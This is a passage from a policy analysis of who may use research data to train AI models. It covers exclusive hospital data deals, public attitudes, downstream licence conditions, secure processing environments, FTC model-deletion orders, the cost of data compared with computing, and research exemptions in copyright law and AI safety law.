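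Such a ban would have prevented Paige's exclusive licence, but it would also have shut out every other company. A narrower rule would ban only exclusive deals. In 2019 the British government told NHS organisations not to enter exclusive arrangements for raw data, which lets several companies work on the same records and allows hospitals to change partners.

Rules about who may use data don't ensure that patients are told about it. That would take a separate duty to publish each agreement, including what the company gets and what it gives in return. Under such a duty, patients would have learned about the Royal Free and Chicago agreements much sooner, and Sloan Kettering's pathologists might not have had to learn about their hospital's deal online.

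### Public attitudes to commercial access

Most people in Britain accept commercial research on health data under certain conditions, but a substantial minority does not. The polling company Ipsos MORI surveyed 2,017 adults and held workshops with 246 people for *The One-Way Mirror* (2016), a study commissioned by the Wellcome Trust. Just over half of those surveyed supported access for companies doing health research. When asked to choose, 61% said they would rather let companies have the data than lose the benefits of the research, while 25% said they would rather the research did not happen.

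The workshops help explain the numbers. Participants wanted to know whether the public would benefit, and most rejected any use for insurance or marketing. UK Biobank's decision to exclude insurers fits these views better than a ban on all companies would.

A 2020 survey of more than 2,000 people for Understanding Patient Data and the Ada Lovelace Institute found that 63% did not know that the NHS gave outside organisations access to data, and 82% expected the NHS to publish information about such partnerships.

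Americans seem much less willing to share health data with technology companies. Rock Health, an investment firm, surveyed 4,000 adults in 2018 and found that 72% would share health data with their doctor but only 11% with a technology company. The question was about sharing in general rather than for approved research, so the gap between the two countries is probably smaller than it looks. All three surveys predate ChatGPT, and people may feel differently about chatbot developers.

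Patients' actions are better evidence than their answers to polls. In June 2021, after heavy press coverage of a plan to collect everyone's GP records in one national database, more than a million people in England opted out of sharing their data for research and planning. This supports the prediction that distrust leaves researchers with less data. It doesn't show how much of the distrust was about companies, because critics also objected to the plan's short notice and scale.

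### The case for involving companies

Sloan Kettering argued that no single hospital could pay to develop diagnostic software, test it, and bring it to market. Paige later produced the first AI pathology product cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration, which gives the argument some support. If commercial use had been banned, the slides might have stayed in storage.

The exclusive licence is harder to justify this way. Richard Beattie, the hospital board's honorary chairman, said that insiders invested because "we couldn't find investors" elsewhere. But the pathology chairman, one of Paige's founders, told colleagues that Google had twice asked for access to the slides and been turned down. Beattie denied that the hospital had held serious talks with Google. Without open bidding, nobody can tell whether the hospital needed to offer exclusivity. Paige could also have protected its investment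 by patenting its software while other companies studied the same slides.

Some findings can be used without a new product. During the pandemic, the RECOVERY trial in Britain showed that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid hospitals already had, saved the lives of some patients with severe COVID-19, and doctors started prescribing it. medConfidential uses this example to argue that researchers should take such findings out of a secure environment and leave large models inside. That works well for a discovery about an existing drug, but a diagnostic model has to leave the environment if hospitals elsewhere are going to use it. Someone also has to maintain the model for years, and this is the work for which a company is most useful.

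## Keeping a research condition in force after data or models change hands

A hospital that supplies records to a university can require the university to use them only for research. That restriction is harder to enforce against a company that later gets the records, or a model trained on them, from the university. A downstream condition is a restriction that binds the recipient after such a transfer.

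Suppose a university trains a language model in 2030 to recognise messages from teenagers at risk of self-harm. It starts from a general model whose makers allow only non-commercial use of the weights. It trains that model further on posts from a social media platform, then on psychiatric notes inside a secure processing environment. Two years later the professor in charge founds a company to sell the finished model to schools and messaging apps, although the original model's makers, the platform and the hospitals all supplied their material for research.

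### Why conditions weaken

A contract binds only the parties who agreed to it. If the university promised the platform not to commercialise the posts and then gives them to the company, the platform can sue the university for breach. The platform usually has no contract claim against the company, but may have a different claim if the company knowingly induced the breach. Sometimes there is no promise to enforce. In 2014 the dating site OkCupid gave nearly three million users' photos to Clarifai, a facial recognition company, without "any formal or contractual restrictions" on their use, according to an official complaint quoted by Townhall (2026).

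Copies can also spread beyond the people who agreed to the research condition. In February 2023 Meta offered its first Llama model to approved researchers for non-commercial use only. About a week later someone posted the weights on a public forum, where people could download them without agreeing to Meta's terms.

A trained model may not legally count as a copy of its training data. In November 2025 a High Court judge in London held that Stability AI's image generator was not an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs, because its weights did not store them. A week later, in GEMA v OpenAI, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained song lyrics that they could reproduce. Section 29A's limits on passing on copies would not stop a British university from selling its model under the London reasoning, but under the Munich reasoning, whether they would depends on what the model has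 memorised.

### Vetting the applicant

The earliest control is to vet researchers before they receive data. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, gives vetted researchers access to data from the largest platforms and search engines to study systemic risks, such as harm to children. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) requires each researcher to show affiliation with a research organisation, as the copyright directive defines it, and to declare independence from commercial interests relevant to the project. The application must disclose the project's funding, and the researchers must commit to publishing their results free of charge.

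A national regulator, the Digital Services Coordinator, normally decides within 80 working days (about four months). Copyright law has no such stage, so a university decides for itself whether it qualifies, and a claimant like Kneschke has to look for evidence of company influence afterwards. Under the platform rules, the regulator starts with the funder's name and the amount, nature and duration of the support. The overview it must publish covers the topic, the data and the access arrangements, but not the funding.

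This control would stop the professor from requesting the posts on behalf of a company that already existed. It also excludes a company's own safety researchers, however good their study. Its main weakness is the evidence it accepts, since recital 11 lists a declaration as one way researchers can demonstrate independence. Even an honest declaration describes only the researcher's situation at the time, so the professor could truthfully declare no commercial plans in 2030 and develop some in 2032.

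The regulator can anticipate this when it sets the terms of access, which may include contractual clauses between the researchers and the platform. It could require new approval before anyone sells a model trained on the posts. It has to plan early, because a platform may not add its own deletion or storage rules if the terms do not mention them.

Vetting for health data has a similar gap. Andacheh and colleagues recommend that research applicants make binding commitments against misuse, but they say that a monitoring system to identify misuse needs further work.

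### Non-commercial licences

Unlike an ordinary contract, a licence can set conditions for people who have never dealt with the owner. Under the Creative Commons non-commercial licences, which many dataset makers use, everyone who receives a copy gets permission directly from the owner on the same terms, and a company that breaks the terms loses that permission. Permission depends on the purpose of the use, so a company may use the data for a non-commercial study, but a university may not use it mainly to make money.

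The licensor must own a right in the data, however. A university that collects other people's posts does not own the copyright in them. It may own the EU's separate database right if it invested substantially in the collection, but the United States has no equivalent. Creative Commons licences also do not restrict uses that copyright exceptions allow. If fair use or Article 4 allows a company to train on the data, the company can ignore the non-commercial term, unless a court treats that term as a valid opt-out.

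Whether a data licence also applies to a model trained on the data is unsettled. If the model contains protected parts of the data, the licence may restrict how the model is used. If it contains none, the data owner needs a contract that expressly covers trained models to restrict its use, and that contract will not bind a third party who receives only the weights.

It is unclear whether copyright protects a model's weights as anyone's creative work, because software sets them during training. If it does not, a non-commercial licence on the weights is only a contract, and a company that downloads them from a third party may never have agreed to it.

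The professor's company would find these gaps harder to use than a stranger would. The professor knows the terms, and investors will probably ask whether the company has the right to sell its only product. The university also has to sign a transfer agreement with the company, and the platform and the model's makers can require the university to include their restrictions in it. The restrictions are passed on this way until somebody in the chain leaves the clause out or publishes the weights. Jewitt and colleagues found that non-commercial terms usually disappear from the labels on models and applications.

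A licence is easy to attach, but it can deter harmless uses. For example, a charity that runs a helpline and charges schools a small fee might not know whether it is allowed to use the model.

### Training inside a secure environment

In a secure processing environment, the university never holds a copy of the psychiatric notes, so it cannot pass one to the company. Only non-personal data is allowed out, and the model may not qualify if it has memorised individual patients' records. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) notes that the records models memorise are often outliers, so a teenager with a rare combination of diagnoses is at greater risk than a typical patient.

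The non-binding *D7.2 Guideline for Health Data Access Bodies on data minimisation, pseudonymisation, anonymisation* (Brinkmann, Augello and colleagues, 2026) advises that researchers must reduce the privacy risk, while the health data access body is finally responsible for ensuring that an exported model does not leak personal information. If a large model is difficult to assess, the guideline tells researchers to train on anonymised data or use a technique such as differential privacy.

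#### Testing for leaks

The usual test is a membership inference attack. The tester gives the model some records from its training data and some from elsewhere, then uses its behaviour to guess which are which. If the guesses are much better than chance, the model has retained information about individuals.

A failed attack is weaker evidence because the model may be safe or the test may be too weak, as Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes*. They give the example of a test that wrongly flags one record in a thousand. With 50,000 patients' notes, it would produce about 50 flags even if the model had leaked nothing, and a handful of patients whose notes the model had memorised would not stand out.

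*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026), by contrast, concludes that the attacks are unreliable against well-trained models with a reasonable amount of computing, so relying on them can exaggerate the risk and lead developers to degrade their models unnecessarily. The two papers are compatible because a test can raise false alarms on one model and miss real leaks on another. Brännvall and colleagues therefore want testers to try each method first on cases with known answers.

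#### A mathematical limit

Differential privacy limits the leak in advance by adding random noise during training, so that no single patient's records can change the result much. In its basic form, it guarantees that if two training sets differ only in one patient's records, no outcome of training is more than e^ε times as likely with one set as with the other. If ε is 0.1, that factor is about 1.1, so the model reveals almost nothing about whether a particular teenager's notes were included. If ε is 8, the factor is nearly 3,000, although the actual leakage may be far lower.

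Small values of ε make a model less accurate, and for large models the loss can be severe. Brännvall and colleagues know of no data protection authority that has set an acceptable value. Brinkmann and colleagues suggest training a second model without the noise and comparing the two inside the environment, so that the researchers can see how much accuracy the noise removes. For a model that detects signs of self-harm, they would want to know how many more at-risk teenagers it misses when trained with the noise.

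#### The work of checking

The Regulation does not say how access bodies should verify that an export is anonymous. According to TEHDAS2's *D7.4 Technical, functional and security specifications of Secure Processing Environments* (2026), the task ranges from straightforward to "outright impossible", and thorough review would need experts in every field of health research. The specification favours training researchers, giving them automated feedback and keeping a copy of everything they export in case someone raises a concern later. Access bodies can charge users for output checks, as TEHDAS2's *Guideline on how to use data in a secure processing environment* (2025) explains, so a small university group may pay for a review and still have its export refused.

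British secure environments already have this problem. *A hierarchical approach for assessing the vulnerability of tree-based classification models* (2025) cites a UK study that found too little understanding and too few tools for checking machine learning models. It also notes that refusing to release a model prevents other researchers from reproducing the results. Ritchie calls such checking a specialist activity. In *From regulation to realisation* (Tauscher, Kari and Gersch, 2026), a design for a secure environment under the new rules covered many of the legal duties, but enforcing permit conditions and keeping a complete audit trail remained open problems.

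Export review also protects patients' privacy but does not restrict who profits. If the access body decides that the self-harm model contains no personal data, the university may export the model, and the export rule does not prevent its sale to the professor's company. Only the permit or a contract can restrict that sale.

#### Keeping the weights

The university could instead keep the weights on its own computers and let customers send messages for the model to assess. Brännvall and colleagues stress that nobody can withdraw weights after sharing them, whereas the operator of a query service can change its rules or shut it down. The university could serve schools and refuse an advertiser that wants to find unhappy teenagers. This enforces a purpose condition better than a licence does, because a customer who breaks the rules loses access.

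Letting customers query a model that the university hosts only partly solves the problem. The university has to pay for computers and staff for as long as anyone uses the model. Customers keep the answers they have already received, can get around query limits with several accounts, and might train a rival model on the answers.

The legal status of released weights can change too. Draft guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, published for consultation in July 2026, say that anonymous data should be treated as personal again if re-identification becomes a significant risk. A new attack in 2035 could therefore bring data protection duties back for everyone holding the self-harm model, even though the university may not know where all the copies are.

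### Disclosure of training sources

Once a model is on the market, outsiders need to know what went into it before they can object. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, including those that release their weights openly, to publish a summary of their training content. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and providers of older ones have until August 2027. Under the official template, providers list the main public datasets and the most heavily used web domains, but not every work.

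A summary does not prevent misuse by itself, but a photographer could learn from it that a company had trained on a research dataset, and then ask on what legal basis. It would be more useful if it also listed the terms on which each major source had been available. Naming a well-known research dataset reveals little, though developers object that such lists expose trade secrets.

Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models*, write that commercial language model services do not disclose their training data, and that this prevents creators from exercising their rights. A summary by domain would give creators far less information than they need, because a novelist who learns that a developer used a large book collection still does not know whether it contained a particular novel.

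The self-harm model would probably escape the duty because it does one narrow task and so is unlikely to count as a general-purpose model. The makers of the original model would have to list their own sources if they had put it on the EU market, but they know nothing about the posts and notes that the university added, which are the sources that came with research conditions.

### Orders to delete models

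When a company has trained a model on data it should not have had, a regulator can order it to delete the model as well as the data. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has done this in several settlements. Commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, quoted by the law firm Mintz (2024), explained that companies should not profit from illegally collected data or from any algorithm they developed with it.

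The FTC alleged that Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever, had turned on face recognition for most users without asking and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts, despite promising to delete them. The 2021 settlement required Everalbum to delete those photos, along with the models and algorithms it had developed from users' pictures. Commissioner Rohit Chopra called this an "important course correction", according to JOLT Digest, because earlier settlements had let Google and Facebook keep such technology, though Facebook had paid $5 billion.

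Weil's *FTC orders destruction of algorithms created from unlawfully acquired data* (2021) notes that Ever had shut down in August 2020, before the order, but that the company's other business, Paravision, continued to operate.

A remedy can come years after data changes hands, as it did with OkCupid's user photos. Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) reports that Clarifai's founder asked for the data in 2014, when some OkCupid executives were investors in Clarifai. The FTC began investigating after a newspaper article in 2019. In March 2026 it announced a settlement that prohibits OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group Americas from misrepresenting their privacy policies. The settlement required no payment or deletion, according to Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies*.

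Although the FTC had not accused Clarifai of wrongdoing, the company certified in April that it had deleted the three million photos, and told a member of Congress that it had deleted the models trained on them. By then it had held the photos for almost twelve years. Reuters could not find out how many models there were or how long Clarifai had used them. The FTC acted against the business that had broken its promise to users, not the company that received the photos, which limits the remedy when data changes hands.

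Law360 reports that deletion was a common remedy under the FTC's previous chair, Lina Khan, in cases involving companies such as Amazon and Weight Watchers. Commissioner Mark Meador now says that all options are open but that a remedy "needs to actually solve the problem". Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* (2025) reports that the agency has also withdrawn its 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing service. That order did not concern unlawfully collected training data, so its withdrawal is better evidence of the agency's attitude to regulating AI than of its position on deletion.

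The FTC usually could not act against an American university in the example's position, because the agency's authority does not cover most non-profits. It does have authority over the professor's company, but it would have to show that the company had acted unfairly or deceptively. Buying a model from a university that had broken a research condition might not be enough.

The EU's data protection authorities have a more direct power. In a 2024 opinion, they said that they could order the deletion of a model developed with unlawfully processed personal data. They also expected a company that takes over another developer's model to check whether that developer broke the law. But they said that if the model is truly anonymous, the earlier breach should not affect its later use. Anonymisation could therefore protect the company as well as the teenagers.

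Deleting a model harms people who did nothing wrong. If schools already rely on it, they lose a service because of a decision made years earlier at the university. The regulator could instead require the removal of only the unlawful records, but Brännvall and colleagues explain that doing so exactly means retraining at least part of the model, while approximate methods that need less computing are hard to verify. A regulator also cannot enforce a deletion order against copies it does not know about.

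### Payment when a research model becomes commercial

The law could allow the transfer but charge for it once the model reaches the market, as RELX and CREATe proposed to the British consultation. This would remove much of the financial reason for data laundering, because a company could no longer avoid a fee by getting its model from a university.

A law would have to attach the charge to whoever sells the model, because a contractual promise by the university would be as weak as any other promise it makes about what a buyer will do. The law would also need to cover companies that give a model away and earn money from advertising or support.

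Someone then has to divide the money. Suppose the professor's company sells €2 million worth of subscriptions a year and owes 3%, or €60,000. If the university trained the model on five million posts, that is 1.2 cents per post. Paying each author would cost far more than the author would receive. It would also be hard to show which posts contributed most, a problem Wührl and colleagues describe as largely unsolved. They suggest that blanket licences could meet some financial aims without such detail. A collecting society could receive the €60,000 and distribute it by a simple rule, as these societies already do with photocopying fees.

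Payment is a better remedy for copyright holders than for patients. A publisher whose articles went into a commercial model has lost a possible licence fee, which a payment can replace. A patient who agreed only to research may object to the sale at any price. The hospital could accept a share of the revenue on the patient's behalf, but that would give it a reason to approve more sales.

### Publishing the results for everyone

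The other design lets companies benefit but gives none of them an exclusive advantage. To get the data, researchers would have to commit to publishing their results for everyone. The Digital Services Act already requires vetted researchers to make their results available free of charge. A private deal that gave the professor's company exclusive access to the findings would break that commitment.

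The Delegated Regulation does not specify whether a trained model counts as a result. If researchers have to publish only a paper, the company can still get exclusive use of the weights, which are worth much more to it. If they must publish the weights too, the company cannot get exclusive use, and investors may be less willing to pay for the testing and maintenance that schools would need. The original works' authors gain nothing in either case.

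Some models should not be public. A model that has memorised psychiatric notes could expose patients, and a detector of distressed teenagers would be useful to people who want to exploit them, even if it reveals nothing about the patients in its training data. For the self-harm model, a better condition would be to publish the methods and error rates and offer the model as a query service to any school or app on the same terms. The professor's company could run that service and charge for it, but the university could not promise the company exclusivity.

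## Whether organisational form limits who trains capable models

Reserving data for universities and charities will do little to shift the training of capable AI models from companies to those organisations unless three conditions hold. Developers must need the data and have no substitute for it, companies must be unable to get it in practice, and non-commercial developers must have the computers and staff to use it.

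### Who trains the strongest models

As of December 2026, the strongest public models come from three American companies: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Chinese companies make the best models whose weights anyone can download, and these are some months behind. No university or charity is known to have a general-purpose model at either level.

One of the largest public projects is Apertus, a language model built by two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. According to EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the team trains it on a public supercomputer in Lugano and publishes the weights, the code and details of the data. The largest version has 70 billion weights. Lavrovsky (2026), the project's community lead, puts its training data at 17 trillion tokens as of version 1.5, released in July 2026.

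Ibrahim (2026), in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, reports more than four million downloads and at least 70 outside deployments of Apertus. The canton of Ticino uses it to translate administrative documents. The model is much weaker at programming, mathematics and multi-step tasks. Federico Magnolfi, who works at a Swiss firm that uses Apertus, estimated that the first version was already about two years behind the best American models when it launched in 2025. This gap makes Apertus poor evidence that public institutions can take over the training of the strongest models. It does not mean the project failed, since its makers say they are not trying to compete with those models.

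The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American non-profit, builds the OLMo models. It trained the largest OLMo 3 model, released in November 2025, on about six trillion tokens, mostly from web pages and scientific papers. The work took about 56 days on 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips, which comes to $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. In Ai2's tests, the model performed nearly as well as Alibaba's Qwen 3 model of similar size, which was trained on about six times as much text.

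EleutherAI, the group behind The Pile, tried to train models without unlicensed text. In June 2025 it and its partners published the Common Pile, eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources. They used it to train two seven-billion-parameter models called Comma, which roughly matched Meta's 2023 Llama models of the same size. The Comma models did well on science and programming questions and worse on everyday common sense.

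### Whether developers need reserved data

The Comma models show that a developer can build a useful model from open text, but they are small and were about two years behind. AI companies have argued that nobody could build the best current models without copyrighted works. They have a motive to say this because they want a copyright exception, but no developer has yet disproved it by building a leading model from open text alone.

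However, a developer may need copyrighted text without needing text that only researchers may use. Ai2, a US non-profit, relies on fair use for unlicensed web pages, as Meta does. Its non-profit status gives it a better argument on the first fair use factor, but it has no exemption that companies lack.

The universities that made Apertus could have claimed research status in many countries. Instead, according to the model card, *Apertus v1.5 8B*, they respected data owners' opt-outs where possible, even retroactively. They therefore gave up some material that the EU's research exception lets universities mine.

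EPFL and its partners had good reason to exclude works whose owners had opted out. They release Apertus under a licence that allows commercial use and designed it with European AI law in mind. A company in Munich would be less willing to build a product on a model if it knew the training data included such works. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, which adapted Apertus for Southeast Asian languages, told Ibrahim that full openness means going without some data, which makes a model perform worse. A university that wants companies to adopt its model may therefore use only the data a careful company would have used.

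Health records are harder to replace, because a model cannot learn to read hospital discharge letters from public text such as Wikipedia. But the European Health Data Space will let companies apply for these records too, so access will depend more on the project's purpose than on the applicant's legal form.

#### Synthetic data

A developer can also replace some human writing with text that another model generates. *It's All Training* (2026) describes a fully synthetic training collection called SYNTH. Generating the final version took about 6,145 H100 GPU hours, or 16,044 including development runs. At $2 an hour, the final version would cost about $12,000, or $32,000 with the development runs.

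Those figures leave out the cost of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which produced the examples used to train SYNTH's helper models. Google had already paid to train Gemini on its own data. The controlled comparisons used models with only 600 million weights, less than a hundredth the size of Apertus, so they can't show whether the method would produce a leading model.

Synthetic data weakens the effect of reserving human-written works for non-commercial research, because companies can use synthetic data as easily as universities can. It may also make universities more dependent on companies. If the best way to get training text is to generate it with a commercial model, the company that owns the model can set the price and terms.

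### Comparing the price of data and computing

Suppose a group of universities wants to train a model the size of Apertus from scratch, with 70 billion weights and 17 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per weight for each token:

6 × 70 billion × 17 trillion ≈ 7.1 × 10^24 operations.

An H100 chip can perform at most about 989 trillion operations per second. If the universities achieve 40% of that, they need about five million chip-hours, which cost $10 million at $2 each. *It's All Training* assumes 20%, which would double the cost to $20 million. Neither figure includes salaries or failed experiments.

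They might also want 100,000 modern books and have to pay for them. Anthropic's settlement over pirated books came to about $3,000 per book. That price settled a lawsuit, so it helps to compare it with a licence agreed in 2024, in which the publisher HarperCollins offered an AI company some of its titles for three years at $5,000 each.

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | 5 million chip-hours at $2 | $10 million |
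| Books at the settlement value | 100,000 at $3,000 | $300 million |
| Books at the HarperCollins price | 100,000 at $5,000 | $500 million |

The books would cost at least 30 times as much as the computing. For the price of the computing run, the universities could license about 3,300 books at the settlement value. The million old books that Harvard released average about 242,000 tokens each, so 100,000 books of that length would supply 24 billion tokens, or roughly one in every 700 tokens of the training data.

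At these prices, a copyright exemption can be worth far more to a university than free computing time. However, prices for a few selected books are a poor guide to the cost of millions of web pages, most of which would sell for much less, if they sold at all.

Anthropic could afford the $1.5 billion it agreed to pay, which would cover about 150 computing runs of this size. The UK government's impact assessment, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), compares worldwide revenue from AI training datasets, £2.2 billion, with total investment in AI of £197 billion in 2024. Data sales were therefore about 1% of investment. This share is low partly because developers took so much text without paying, and it would rise if they had to license everything. Even so, requiring everyone to pay would probably exclude universities and start-ups before it stopped the largest companies.

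### How companies get the data anyway

Large companies can often buy licences for data that the law does not let them use without permission. Reddit now requires permission from anyone who wants to collect its users' posts automatically, and it has sold licences to OpenAI and Google. The UK government counted about 14 major licensing deals reported in 2024 with content providers that had a British parent company. Four AI companies, all American, signed these deals. Some companies also own social media platforms and can train on what their users write.

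A university may have a legal right to mine Reddit posts but no way to get them. Websites increasingly use technical barriers as well as written opt-outs, and by one estimate 79% of top news sites have some protection against AI scraping. An exemption permits copying but doesn't provide access to the material, which a licence usually does. So a company that can pay for licences may get more of the opted-out material than researchers who are legally allowed to copy it.

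#### Getty Images v Stability AI

A company can also train its model in a country with more permissive rules. Stability AI, which is based in London, did this when it trained Stable Diffusion in the United States.

Getty Images, which sells licences for photographs, sued Stability in London in 2023. It first claimed that training the model infringed its copyright, but dropped that claim during the trial in June 2025 because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. It still claimed that Stability was dealing in an infringing copy by importing the finished model.

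In November 2025 the judge accepted that an intangible object such as a model could be an "article" under the British rules on imports, but she rejected the claim because the model's weights did not store Getty's photographs. The UK government noted in March 2026 that the judgment was under appeal. If it stands, a developer can avoid Britain's non-commercial condition by training abroad, provided the model does not contain copies of the works it was trained on. Where a developer trains would then matter more than whether it is a university or a company.

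Parliament could close this route by applying British copyright law to every model sold in Britain, wherever the developer trained it. The government assessed such a rule and thought it might increase payments to British authors, but warned that some developers might delay their models or withdraw them from the country. In 2024 Meta cancelled the European release of one of its Llama models, citing unpredictable regulation. But the government found no such withdrawals in response to the EU's rules on disclosing training data.

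### Studies of mining exceptions

The evidence that permissive copyright helps researchers is better than the evidence that restrictive copyright restrains companies. In *Copyright's impact on data mining in academic research*, Handke, Guibault and Vallbé (2021) counted 18,441 articles related to data mining, published between 1993 and 2014, from 42 large economies. They compared each country's share of data mining papers with its copyright rules, controlling for national income, population and broadband use.

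Data mining papers made up a significantly smaller share of research in countries where academics needed the copyright owner's consent to mine. Among those countries, stronger rule of law was associated with less mining research. This would be expected if copyright were the obstacle, because researchers are more likely to obey copyright law where the rule of law is stronger.

The study cannot fully separate the effects of copyright from those of other differences between countries. A country that allows mining might also have more computer scientists. The study ends in 2014, so it covers neither the EU research exception nor the training of chatbots. It also counts papers without measuring how capable any model was. It supports giving researchers an exemption, but it provides no evidence that keeping companies out would produce better university models.

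Palmedo, Imran and colleagues found in *Measuring Change in Copyright Exceptions for Text and Data Mining* that most countries allow some unauthorised copying for research, but only for certain users, uses or types of work. High-income countries tend to be more permissive, and have become slightly more so over the past two decades. A company that can afford to choose where it trains can therefore consider several rich countries.

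Since 2014, Britain has allowed text and data mining without a licence only for non-commercial research, so its experience is a rough test of that restriction. The UK government is not aware of any frontier models (the most capable general-purpose ones) being trained in British data centres. British companies developed about 11% of the world's "notable models" in 2010–14, about 3% in 2020–24 and none in 2025. The government thinks copyright is probably a barrier, but says access to computing and energy prices may also explain the decline.

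These numbers cover only companies. They are consistent with the view that a non-commercial condition leads companies to train models abroad, but they cannot prove it. British universities train many models, according to a database that the government cites, but none is known to have used the exception to build a frontier model in Britain. The non-commercial condition may have discouraged companies from training in Britain without giving universities what they needed to take the companies' place.

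The same assessment cites American research which found that technology and hardware firms in countries with fair use regimes spent 5.25% more on research and development than firms in more restrictive countries. This is a correlation too, and countries with fair use may attract technology firms for other reasons. In a theoretical model by Yang and Zhang, also cited there, lenient rules improve AI models while existing text is plentiful, but once it is scarce they slow later progress by discouraging people from writing more.

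In the Lisbon Council's policy brief, which Meta funded, Biga gives a much larger figure, estimating that letting owners opt out would cost the EU €258 billion in possible growth by 2035, compared with allowing all mining. He also warns that strict rules would push technology companies abroad because they can move easily, and the Getty case shows that this can happen.

His GDP estimates are much less convincing, because they depend on his assumptions about how far licensing would slow AI development. Meta trains models on copyrighted works and would benefit from the policy he recommends, which is a good reason to check his assumptions but not enough to reject them. The estimates also do not distinguish models trained by companies from those trained by universities.

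### OpenAI's change of form

An organisation can also change its legal form after it has collected its data. OpenAI started in December 2015 as a non-profit research laboratory. To train GPT-2, a language model it announced in February 2019, it collected the text of about eight million web pages that Reddit users had recommended.

A month later OpenAI set up a company that could take investors' money, with the first investors' returns capped at 100 times their investment. The non-profit kept control of the company. In 2020 OpenAI trained GPT-3 partly on an expanded version of the Reddit-based collection and began selling access to the model. A regulator applying a pure status test would have treated OpenAI as a charity when it assembled the original collection, and would have needed a separate rule to stop it from later using that collection in a commercial product.

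In October 2025 OpenAI's for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, an American type of company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and kept the power to appoint the company's directors. Microsoft held roughly 27%. The attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to oppose the change after obtaining commitments on safety and on the non-profit's role.

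A non-profit controlled OpenAI throughout its shift from giving away research to selling one of the world's most widely used products. Europe's rule on decisive influence would not have stopped this shift, because it applies when a company controls a research organisation, and at OpenAI the non-profit controlled the company.

A rule could require an organisation to delete its collection or license the works when it becomes commercial, but OpenAI's history shows how hard it is to choose the date. The date could be 2019, when investors could first buy in, or 2020, when sales began. A date of 2025 would be too late, because OpenAI had already trained models on the data by then.

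### Research exclusions in AI safety law

AI safety laws raise similar questions. The EU's AI Act has two exclusions for research, and neither depends on the developer's legal form. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development done before a model or system is put on the market or into service, but not testing in real-world conditions. Article 2(6) excludes models and systems developed and put into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development.

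*Challenges in applying the EU AI act research exemptions* (Meszaros, Huys and Ioannidis, 2026) examines what "sole purpose" means. A university that builds a system to analyse images of cancer and uses it only in laboratory studies is outside the Act. If a hospital starts diagnosing patients with it, the Act applies. The Act also applies if a university buys a company's diagnostic system and uses it only for research, because the company did not develop it solely for research.

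Meszaros and colleagues found one case that the text of the Act does not settle. A tool to screen patients for melanoma might be repurposed halfway through development and finished purely for research. They think that, read literally, the Act denies this tool the exclusion because its original purpose was not scientific. In their view, that would make little sense, since the finished tool never affects a patient.

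The paper also raises the opposite concern, that a company could describe a commercial project as research to delay its legal duties. For example, a company might place a diagnostic system in a hospital room, let it record consultations, and send its predictions only to the laboratory, not to any doctor. The company would still be testing the product on real patients. The paper suggests that this may count as real-world testing, which would require approval and the patients' consent. Its examples of evasion are hypothetical, so they show where the Act is open to abuse but are not evidence that anyone has abused it.

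Many honest researchers would also struggle to prove that their sole purpose is non-commercial. Some public funders require universities to work with companies, and a scientist often cannot tell at the start whether a project will have a commercial use.

#### Publishing a model or keeping it inside

Publishing a model can bring a university under the AI Act. Wernick and Meding (2025), in *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices*, point out that the research exemption in Article 2(6) mentions putting a system into service but not placing it on the market. Giving a model away can count as placing it on the market if done as part of a commercial activity. They argue that a researcher who uploads a model to a public site alongside a paper might therefore become responsible for it under the Act, even without planning to sell it.

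The risk applies only to models and systems that the Act regulates, and some open-source releases get lighter treatment. Where the rules apply, a laboratory may have to keep technical documentation and manage risks for years after the students who built the model have left. Fines can reach €15 million for breaking the rules on high-risk systems and €35 million for prohibited uses. Wernick and Meding want clearer protection for publishing research, but not exceptions so generous that companies could use them to avoid their duties.

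A company that keeps a powerful model to itself may be in a better position. OpenAI staff had access to GPT-4 for six months before the public did. In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, Pistillo (2025) calls it an open question whether the Act covers a model that only its developer uses. On his reading, the Act normally applies to such use, but not to a model that the company developed and uses solely for scientific research.

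A company that uses its best model to design more capable ones might claim that exception by calling the work scientific research, though this would be harder to argue if its lawyers and recruiters used the same model. If the argument succeeded, the Act could exclude the company's strongest unreleased model while covering a much weaker one that a university gives away. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, avoids this problem for the largest developers by expressly requiring them to manage catastrophic risks from internal use.

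#### New York's university exemption

New York's RAISE Act, another law on frontier AI, does take developers' legal form into account. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 placed its duties on "large developers", which had spent more than $100 million on computing for frontier models. It excluded accredited colleges and universities to the extent that they were doing academic research. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December after agreeing amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

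The exemption depends on both the developer's status and the purpose of the work, so it would not cover a university's work on a chatbot it sells. Under the June 2025 text, whoever acquired all the intellectual property rights in a frontier model would become the large developer and take on the duties, so a company could not avoid them by buying a finished model outright from a university. This transfer rule would not apply if the university published the weights, or licensed them and kept some rights.

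For now the exemption makes little difference, because no university is known to have spent close to $100 million on training. It would matter more if governments gave universities much larger computers.

### A non-profit model can be just as hazardous

Identical models have the same abilities whether a company or a charity trained them, so they would be equally useful to someone who wants help with a cyberattack.

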